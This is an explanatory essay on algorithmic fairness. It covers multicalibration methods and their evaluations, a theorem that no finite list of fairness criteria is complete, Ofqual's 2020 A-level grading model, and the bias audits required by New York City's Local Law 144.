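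It was partly luck that the algorithm ended up with the right score for all four combinations when the hospital had listed only single attributes. Suppose instead that the four combinations are the same size, and that 40 per cent of younger women and of older men return, but only 20 per cent of older women and of younger men do. If everyone starts with a score of 30 per cent, the scores are right on average for women, men, younger patients and older patients. The algorithm would stop without correcting anything, which is Kearns and colleagues' problem again. To catch these errors, the hospital has to include the combinations in the family of groups.

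### Listing features instead of groups

Some organisations don't know which groups to include in the family. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that many engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, struggled to say which groups needed protection. The paper's method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

MCGrad uses decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree might split people by whether they are under 30 and then by whether they scored above 20 per cent. Each final set is a group within a range of scores, which is what the multicalibration algorithm needs to correct. By default, a round consists of 94 small trees that sort people into at most five sets each. MCGrad then starts another round from the corrected scores, and stops when further rounds no longer improve predictions on records held back from training.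 If even the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

A single round of corrections often leaves or creates errors elsewhere. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the remaining multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of their 11 public datasets. One dataset needed 35 rounds.

On 27 models in live use, Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one simple curve to everybody's scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta switched those models over. On another Meta platform, MCGrad improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7 per cent of 120 models, and later for 80.3 per cent of 65. Some models got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. MCGrad now runs on hundreds of Meta's models and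 produces over a million predictions a second.

Meta's use of multicalibration is the largest known, and it shows that the method is practical. But all the live results measure predictive performance. Tax and colleagues give no live figures by sex, race or age, and don't report whether anyone was treated better. Meta's engineers also would not accept any loss of predictive performance, so the company has not tested what happens when protecting a group makes predictions less accurate overall.

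The public datasets do contain protected groups. MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by an average of 54 per cent on up to 15 groups that researchers had named in advance, compared with 36 per cent for Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm and 51 per cent for a newer method. It was the best method on only 5 of the 11 datasets. Its advantage was far greater on a very large set of automatically generated groups, where it cut the error by 56 per cent and the original algorithm cut it by 1 per cent. However, Tax and colleagues tried only four settings of the original algorithm, which is known to be sensitive to its settings.

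### When ordinary calibration does nearly as well

An evaluation from outside Meta was less favorable. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran two multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models that used tables of personal data, such as income, credit and medical records. They defined 10 to 20 groups in each dataset and looked at the worst-calibrated group. These are the errors, in percentage points, for some of the models trained on a US medical survey.

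| Type of model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Later multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

Isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method, converts each score into a probability by the same rule for everybody and keeps people in the same order. For naive Bayes, a simple model that tends to be overconfident, it achieved nearly all of the improvement. The neural network and the random forest were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved them by a statistically significant amount.

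The 10.4 in every row probably means that the chosen setting used all the data for corrections and left none for training the original model. A score can be well calibrated for every group and still be almost useless. The corrected scores were right 83.5 per cent of the time, but predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 83 per cent of the time, because only about 17 per cent of people in the survey had the outcome.

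Multicalibration worked better on mortgage records, where it lowered the worst group's error by 3 to 7 points, though it also reduced a neural network's accuracy by about 2 per cent. Accuracy fell because the algorithm needs records that the model has not already learned from, which leaves fewer for training. Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration when they kept back 40 per cent of the training data for corrections, but the best accuracy when they kept back only 10 per cent.

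Multicalibration helped most clearly on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, in one case from 7 points to 2. But isotonic regression sometimes did better. For a model that detects abusive online comments, it reduced the error from 6 points to 3.2, while multicalibration reduced it only to 4.3.

Ordinary calibration can help every group when a model makes the same kind of mistake about everybody, such as overestimating all risks, but not when groups with the same score need opposite corrections, like the women and men in the hospital example. Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that, in tables of personal data, models that are well calibrated overall rarely make large opposite errors about the groups people usually name.

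Tax and colleagues dispute this. In their tests, isotonic regression did much worse than MCGrad, and protecting groups didn't reduce accuracy. Dataset size may explain the disagreement. Hansen and colleagues' largest table had 200,000 records, while Tax and colleagues' had 3.2 million. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8 per cent on the medical survey, which had about 11,000 people, but by 93 per cent on the largest dataset. Multicalibration seems worthwhile when there is a lot of data and a large error to correct, and a small employer or a city welfare office may have neither.

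### How much data small groups need

When an algorithm checks thousands of small groups, the scores for many will look wrong by chance. Suppose a score correctly gives each of ten people a 30 per cent chance of the outcome. In about 15 per cent of such groups, five or more people will have it, and the score will seem at least 20 points too low. Adjusting the scores for these groups would make them worse. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, show that measures which ignore this problem pick up mostly noise. Their own measure, which Tax and colleagues used, divides each group's error by the error expected from chance and reports the largest result. As a result, a real error must be much bigger in a small group than in a large one to stand out.

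Estimating a 30 per cent rate to within 5 points takes about 320 people. An organisation would need roughly 320,000 records to do that in each of ten score ranges for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. If parents were a tenth of those cases and were spread evenly over ten score ranges, each range would have had 34 parents, enough to estimate a 50 per cent rate only to within about 17 points. Multicalibration would have made the city examine parents as a group if "has children" was in its list of features, but the results might have been too imprecise to trust.

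The mathematical guarantees require even more data. Hansen and colleagues note that the amount the original algorithm needs grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes sixteen times as many records.

Computing time also grows with the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the original algorithm took about 5,000 microseconds to score one person, and MCGrad took about 20. MCGrad's trees search for the groups instead of going through a list, but they can miss some.

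One way to reduce these requirements is to use a weaker condition than multicalibration. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares multicalibration with multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average score in each group be correct. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many records under multiaccuracy, compared with sixteen times as many under multicalibration. But multiaccuracy allows overconfident scores. If a model gives half of a group a score of 20 per cent and the other half 80 per cent, but 50 per cent of each half have the outcome, the group's average score is correct while every individual score is off by 30 percentage points.

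Gopalan and colleagues propose intermediate conditions. The simplest multiplies each person's error by their score before averaging. In this example, the scores of 20 per cent are 30 points too low, which gives 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the scores of 80 per cent are 30 points too high, which gives 0.8 × 30 = 24. The weighted errors no longer cancel, so the test detects the overconfidence.

### What a multicalibrated score can still get wrong

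Even when the scores in the worked example are correct for all four combinations, the hospital still has to decide whom to call. If it flags every patient who scores above 35 per cent, it flags all 200 younger women and nobody else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 100/240 = 42% | 0/480 = 0% |
| False negative rate | 60/160 = 38% | 120/120 = 100% |

Every score is accurate, yet the error rates are almost as far apart as they can be. Better inputs would narrow the gap by helping the hospital tell the younger women apart. But when groups have different base rates, a multicalibrated score can't also have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly.

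The method also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues address errors that arise in analysing data, not bias in the data. The American hospital score was already about equally well calibrated for cost among Black and white patients, so multicalibrating it by race would have changed very little.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) relaxes this requirement a little, with a method that can work when an organisation has confirmed only some of the true cases. Suppose a hospital knows from a survey that 200 of its 1,000 patients have a disease, but has confirmed only 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 (40 per cent) are older patients with a score of 20 per cent, then about 80 of the 200 probably are too. If the hospital has 300 older patients with that score, their scores predict only 60 cases, so the scores are too low.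 The calculation works only if the confirmed cases resemble the unconfirmed ones. It would fail for arrests if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another.

A change in the population is sometimes less of a problem. If scores are right for both younger and older patients, they stay right when the hospital starts to see more older ones, but not if a new drug makes older patients healthier than expected from the records. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after a change of that kind.

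Finally, multicalibration requires data on who belongs to which group. An organisation that deliberately leaves sex or race out of its model can't correct scores by either one without putting it back. Multicalibrating the kidney formula by race would bring back something like the multiplier that American doctors had just removed.

### Why no checklist of criteria is complete

Multicalibration covers many groups but only one fairness criterion. Adding more criteria can never certify a system as fair, as Matsui Smola and Smola prove in what they call the Pokémon theorem. If two groups' data differ in any way, then for any finite list of criteria that a system passes, there is another criterion that it fails.

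In this framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for everyone the system selects and 0 for everyone else. Suppose half of Group A earn £20,000 and half earn £40,000, while everyone in Group B earns £30,000. Average income is the same in both groups, but the share earning more than £35,000 is 50 per cent in Group A and zero in Group B. Other groups could match on both measures and differ on a third.

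The proof treats the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many directions. Each criterion on a list measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and a system passes if that distance is zero. If the system passes every criterion, the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list. But the groups differ, so the arrow has some length, and a criterion that measures along the arrow itself will not give zero. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

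Unlike the theorems behind the COMPAS dispute, this one holds even when base rates are equal. It doesn't show that the missed difference is large. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much of the difference the best possible criteria would miss, and in the COMPAS data, with two such criteria, the remainder was too small to measure. But those two criteria are abstract combinations of the data that a court or company wouldn't think to check.

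### Whether every difference is unfair

Mathematically, the two groups will always differ on some measure. This implies unfairness only if every such difference matters morally, which is hard to believe. For example, male and female loan applicants differ in average height, so a criterion that compared their heights would not be met, but a lender that never considers height has not wronged anybody.

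The difference is also a property of the people, not the system. Matsui Smola and Smola accept this and write that unfairness originates in the data. Oddly, this means that if a careful lender and a careless one have the same applicants and pass the same checklist, both have the same amount of "residual unfairness" under the theorem, however differently they treat people on matters the checklist leaves out.

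Identical data would not guarantee fairness either. If two groups of patients had the same spending records but one group was sicker, a hospital that gave extra care to the biggest spenders would be unfair to the sicker group, even though it would meet every fairness criterion based on those records.

A defender of the theorem could reply that passing a checklist never settles whether a system is fair, because nobody knows in advance which differences will matter. That is right, and it is a good reason to distrust a certificate that lists criteria without defending the choice, but it doesn't show that fairness can't be certified at all. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a limited list of criteria can be enough if only a limited set of quantities matters. They recommend choosing criteria for the setting, and suggest that a court might put equal error rates first, while an employer might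 care more about selecting the same share of each group.

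## England's 2020 exam grades: what an official equality analysis left out

An organisation that chooses its fairness criteria to suit the setting must still decide which groups to compare. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a predictive system to grade pupils. Before releasing the grades, it compared pupils by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and poverty, and found no evidence of bias. It withdrew the A-level grades four days after pupils received them.

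The government closed schools in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to choose students. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Ofqual had to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved, and nobody could check the estimates later because the exams never took place.

Ofqual (2020) describes the method and its tests in an interim report. Teachers supplied a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Earlier research suggested that teachers overestimate about a third of grades and underestimate about a sixth, but are good at ranking pupils. For most classes, the model therefore used the ranking and not the teachers' grades.

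Ofqual considered lowering every school's grades by the same amount, but this would have rewarded schools that had graded most generously. It also considered predicting each pupil's result from their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, but rejected this as too unreliable for individuals and "akin to profiling". Instead, the model predicted how many of each grade a school would get in a subject, then assigned those grades to pupils in rank order. It did not adjust for schools that had been improving, because few schools improve steadily enough for the trend to predict the next year's results.

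### One school's chemistry class

Suppose a school entered 60 pupils for chemistry over the previous three years and has 20 in 2020. The exam boards start with the grades of those 60 pupils. To allow for a stronger or weaker class, they sort pupils across the country into ten bands by their GCSE results and look up how each band did in chemistry. They use this national pattern to predict results for the school's past pupils and its current ones. They then multiply the difference between the two predictions by the share of pupils with GCSE records (here 90 per cent) and add the result to the school's past results.

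| Grade | Past results | National pattern, past pupils | National pattern, 2020 pupils | Prediction for 2020 | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A or better | 5% | 14% | 18% | 8.6% | 2 |
| B or better | 25% | 36% | 41% | 29.5% | 6 |
| C or better | 60% | 64% | 69% | 64.5% | 13 |
| D or better | 85% | 86% | 88% | 86.8% | 17 |
| E or better | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.9% | 19 |

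For a B or better, the calculation is 25 + 0.9 × (41 − 36) = 29.5 per cent, or 5.9 pupils, which rounds to six. The top two pupils in the ranking get an A, the next four get a B, and so on down to the last, who fails.

Even if the top pupil is an exceptional chemist with near-perfect GCSEs whose teacher expects an A*, she gets an A. Her GCSEs count only as part of the class's record. In Ofqual's example figures, 36 per cent of pupils in the top GCSE band got an A*, so one such pupil adds about a third of an A* to the school's prediction, which must reach at least half to round up to one. The pupil in last place fails, whatever grade the teacher expected, because three of the 60 earlier pupils failed.

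Finally, the exam boards converted each pupil's position into a notional mark and adjusted the national grade boundaries to bring the grade totals close to what they expected. The chemist would have about 590 marks on a scale where an A* started at 600, so she would get an A* only if the boards lowered that boundary by about ten marks.

### The exemption for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual let small classes keep some or all of their teachers' grades. The rule depended on a type of average of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data. For classes that were the same size every year, those with three or fewer pupils kept their teachers' grades, and those with ten or more got grades from the model alone. For sizes in between, the school's prediction combined the two, with teachers' grades given a weight of 60 per cent in a class of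 six.

About a fifth of A-level entries in 2019 came from classes small enough for the rule to affect them. Ofqual expected the exemption to raise grades, because teachers tend to grade generously. It decided not to lower everyone else's grades to compensate, because that would have penalised pupils in large classes for teachers' generosity to pupils in small ones.

Ofqual also simulated the effect, using 2019 results and assuming that teachers would grade 30 per cent of pupils one grade too high. In the simulation, the share of German entries with an A or A* rose by 5 percentage points. In 2020, the share of A and A* grades was 15.8 points above the statistical prediction in German, which many schools teach to only a few pupils, but only 0.4 points above it in maths.

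### What Ofqual tested before results day

Ofqual and the exam boards tested the model's accuracy by using older results to predict 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with pupils' actual grades. They tried 11 versions and chose one of the most accurate. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its predictions were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 per cent of pupils. The calculation excluded schools with fewer than ten entrants.

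That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every pupil a B would have come within one grade of the actual result for 68 per cent of A-level entries in 2019. The test also ranked pupils by their real exam marks, so it left out any mistakes teachers would make in ranking them, and it did not include the exemption for small classes.

Ofqual's first equality analysis covered three A levels and five GCSEs. It compared each school's predicted 2019 results with its real ones and tested whether the errors depended on the school's mix of pupils, including the shares who were girls, were white, had special educational needs or were eligible for free school meals. The effects were small. The largest, in GCSE history, favoured a disadvantaged group. Where a school's share of poor white pupils was 10 percentage points higher, the model overestimated the share of pupils with at least a grade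 4 (roughly the old C) by 1.6 points.

After the model produced the 2020 grades, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups of pupils with the gaps in the previous two years. These are some of the shares of A-level entries graded A or A*.

| Pupils | 2018 | 2019 | 2020, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free school meals | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Not eligible | 25.3% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
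| Strong GCSEs, poorer areas | 45.3% | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Strong GCSEs, richer areas | 52.7% | 52.1% | 55.8% |

The gap between pupils eligible for free meals and other pupils grew from 6.1 to 7.1 points, but it had been 6.7 in 2018. Ofqual concluded that there was "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias".

Ofqual checked whether the gaps between groups resembled those of earlier years. The model was unlikely to fail this test because it largely repeated each school's earlier results. Only changes in a school's intake, biased rankings or the small-class exemption could have changed the gaps much.

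### Results and withdrawal

On 13 August 2020, A-level pupils, who had not sat exams, learned that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of their teachers' grades and raised 2.2 per cent. It had lowered 3.5 per cent, about 25,000, by two grades or more. The share of entries given a fail rose from 0.3 per cent under the teachers' grades to 1.8 per cent under the model's, an increase of nearly 11,000 fails.

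The number of lowered grades doesn't by itself show that the model was unfair. On average, teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than 2019 results, and the model lowered them by about 0.4 of a grade. The share of entries graded A or A* was 25.2 per cent in 2019, would have been 37.7 per cent with teachers' grades, and was 27.6 per cent with the model's. However, the increase over 2019 was unevenly spread.

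| Type of school | A or A*, 2019 | A or A*, 2020 | Change | Change in C or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points | +2.3 points |
| State comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Academy (state-funded) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 points | +1.9 points |
| State selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |

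Ofqual wrote that the variation reflected differences in a typical year. But between 2018 and 2019, no type of school in this table gained at grade A, and their changes were all within a point of one another. In relative terms, private schools had 11 per cent more top grades than in 2019, comprehensives 10 per cent more and colleges only 1 per cent more. So colleges stand out at least as much as private schools. Many colleges teach A levels to large groups, which the exemption did not cover.

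On 17 August, the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that pupils instead received the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level entries therefore received an A or A*.

### Why the analysis did not predict the trouble

The chemist's case suggests that averages hid the harm. If a hundred poor pupils lose an A they would have earned and a hundred other poor pupils gain one they would not have earned, the average for poor pupils stays the same. Ofqual looked separately at pupils from poorer areas with strong GCSEs and found that their results were slightly better than those of similar pupils in 2019. The same was true in richer areas. So the model did not mark down strong, poor pupils in general. But that group made up about a third of entries from poorer areas and included pupils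 at excellent schools, and Ofqual did not separate out those whose schools had rarely produced a top grade.

The analysis more likely missed the gap between private schools and colleges because it left out the type of school and the exemption for small classes. Private schools generally have smaller classes, so more of their pupils would have kept generous grades. The comparison by free school meals could not show this because Ofqual had no record of eligibility for 16 per cent of the entries it analysed. These probably included most entries from private schools, since the information is collected mainly from state schools. The analysis also left out maths, the most popular A level. Ofqual did not publish an estimate of how much of the private schools' gain came from the exemption, and some of the gain may have come from changes in their pupils.

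A more basic objection is that the design would have been unacceptable even if its averages had been perfect. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of correspondence released under freedom of information law, includes a warning that pupils would be judged "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The writer of the warning also thought that the model would harm pupils at improving schools. Teachers who knew the pupils ranked them, so Ofqual could reply that individual merit did count. But the ranking decided only who got the available grades. In the chemistry class, nothing the top pupil had done could make an A* available without a change to the national boundary.

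These explanations call for different remedies. Ending the exemption would have narrowed the gap between private schools and colleges, mostly by lowering private schools' grades, but the chemist would still have got an A. A quick appeal based on her own work might have helped her without changing the gap. Neither remedy, nor any equality analysis, would satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to limit a pupil's grade because of other people's results.

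### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual's best argument is that accepting every teacher's grade would also be unfair. Some schools had been far more generous than others, so pupils whose teachers had been strict would lose out. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day, but in any year some pupils have a bad day. Higher grades for everyone in 2020 would also put people from other years at a disadvantage in competing for the same jobs and university places.

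Later official reviews supported Ofqual by its own criteria. Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020), in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, compared the teachers' grades, the model's grades and the final grades with the results of 2018 and 2019. Ofqual stated the overall conclusion in the title of *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020). According to Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020), the model's grades would have stayed closer to the earlier pattern of differences between groups than the final grades did, although the differences were small.

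This is good evidence that the model did not widen the usual gaps by sex, ethnicity or poverty. It doesn't address the complaint about the chemist, because the reviews again compared groups defined by pupils' characteristics. According to Stockford's *Equalities analysis*, Ofqual has carried out an equality analysis every year since.

Ofqual also argued that the model was about as accurate as ordinary exam marking, in which two examiners may give the same work different grades. That comparison assumes teachers' rankings were perfect. Pupils who doubt an examiner's mark can also ask for a review of their work, but in 2020 there were no exam papers to review.

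### What a different test could have found

Ofqual could not try the model on a few schools first, as Amsterdam did with its welfare applicants, because every pupil needed a grade in the same month. But it had the data to run several more revealing tests.

Ofqual had already simulated the small-class exemption on 2019 results, subject by subject. If it had also totalled the simulated results by type of school, it would probably have found that private schools gained more than colleges. From June, when teachers submitted their grades, Ofqual could have replaced its assumption about how generous they would be with the grades they actually gave. It would then have had about two months to change the rule or at least prepare an explanation.

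Ofqual could also have calculated the model's false negative rate, which is the share of pupils with an A* in 2019 to whom the model would have given a lower grade, separately for schools with many and few A*s in the past. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pupils at strong schools and 20 of 1,000 at weak schools earned an A*, and that the model awards the right number of A*s in each group but gives some to the wrong pupils.

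| | Strong schools | Weak schools |
|---|---|---|
| Earned an A* | 200 | 20 |
| Model awards an A* | 200 | 20 |
| Earned an A* but denied it | 40 | 10 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

The average error is zero in both groups, but a pupil who deserves an A* is much more likely to get a lower grade at a weak school. Multicalibration could have been used to look for errors among strong pupils at weak schools only if the features had included the school's past results.

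Ofqual's own tests contained an early sign of this problem. In A-level biology, predictions were less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual did not count this as a disadvantage, because the errors were not systematically too high or too low.

Another test could have shuffled the 2019 rankings slightly, to imitate teachers' mistakes, and counted how many more pupils got the wrong grade. Nobody outside the process could have run these tests on the final model in time. According to Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), dated 27 July, schools would not see the model's precise details until results day.

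## New York City's hiring law: bias audits required by statute

Ofqual itself chose which groups to compare, made the comparison and judged the result good enough. New York City's Local Law 144 takes some of those choices away from employers. They may not use certain hiring software until an independent auditor has used the city's formula to measure how it treats applicants of each sex and race. They must also publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

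### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these tools include any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's definition of that phrase, an employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The law doesn't apply if recruiters treat a score as one of several equally important considerations.

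A covered employer must have the tool audited no more than a year before using it and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give candidates ten business days' notice, telling them what the tool assesses and how to ask for an alternative. The fine is $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation and there is no cap, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so using an unaudited tool for a year could in theory cost $546,500.

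These fines are for missing audits and notices, not for bad results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the law doesn't require an employer to act when its audit reveals a large disparity. The employer might be breaking the city's separate law against discrimination, which a different agency enforces.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under what is known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 does not require tools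 to meet it.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 350 | 133 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 120 | 42 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 110 | 33 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Native American men | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Native American women | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.50 |

The ratio is 0.92 for women compared with men, and 0.83 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Both are above 0.8, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is not. Auditors would see this because the law requires them to report results for combinations of race and sex. However, a tool that treated Black women and white men alike would still produce a gap this wide by chance about one time in 18.

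The ratio for Native American women is lower still, but it would be 1.00 if the tool had selected two more of them. A tool with a true selection rate of 40 per cent would select two or fewer out of ten people about one time in six. The law lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids false alarms, but as a result audits often give no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

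The impact ratio tests whether a tool selects applicants from each group at equal rates. Neither it nor a test that changes the names on résumés can show whether the tool identifies capable applicants equally well in each group.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own thresholds, which usually aren't the median. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and these are 70 men and 30 women, women are selected less than half as often as men.

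### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching websites. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which come from employers' real use of a tool. These audits must therefore have come after the tool's first use. They can protect later applicants, at the same employer or another, but not the applicants whose data they used.

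The rules allow an audit of a new tool to use test data if there are too few historical records. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and some of that data was worthless. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs. Pooling gives larger samples for small groups, but it can hide a disparity at one employer.

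| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Both employers could publish the reassuring 0.95. Pooling data can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer, if women apply mostly to the more selective one. Readers of an audit usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why, but pooling is one possible reason.

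In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits had more people with missing information than with complete information. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues imagined that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to a single group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, then:

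*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

In the example of 1,000 applicants, the tool selected 42 of 120 Black men. Suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their race and sex, and all of them were Black men. The selection rate for Black men could then be anywhere from 25 per cent (42/170), if the tool selected none of the 50, to 54 per cent (92/170), if it selected them all. With white men still at 40 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.35. When Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That calculation relies on an extreme assumption, since the unknown applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per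 cent.

In the results as published, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The low ratios were always for a race or a combination of race and sex, never for sex alone. Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the ratios in an earlier set of 13 reports were above 0.8, but that is a share of ratios, not of audits. Those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so 4 per cent below 0.8 works out to an average of about one low ratio per report. Some low ratios will be due to chance when auditors compare so many small groups, and neither figure shows how many tools are biased.

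Auditors did not always use the formula correctly. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

### The market for audits

Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group produced 20 per cent each, and BABL AI produced 16 per cent.

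Auditors are paid by companies that want a good result. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give the answer it wants. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because a company with a bad result could stop using the tool and would then have no duty to publish the audit. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that licensing or accreditation might make auditors more independent.

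In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed. They also said the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering analysis.

### Few audits and no way to count the missing ones

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. By September 2024, around 25 companies had filed audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Employers that complied at first did not always continue. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

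These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the three apart. Consumer Reports' *New Research* similarly criticizes the law for essentially letting companies decide whether it covers them.

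An employer that is unsure whether the law applies to it has good reasons to decide that it is exempt. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and employers that publish nothing have so far faced little risk of a fine.

### What the city did to enforce the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law, and that it had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

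In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that helps to explain the lack of complaints. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. Applicants whose employers gave no notice therefore have the most reason to complain, but are the least likely to know that a tool was used.

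The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. The staff said the department had not followed its own procedures or consulted the city's technology office. This comparison does not measure problems among employers that had published nothing.

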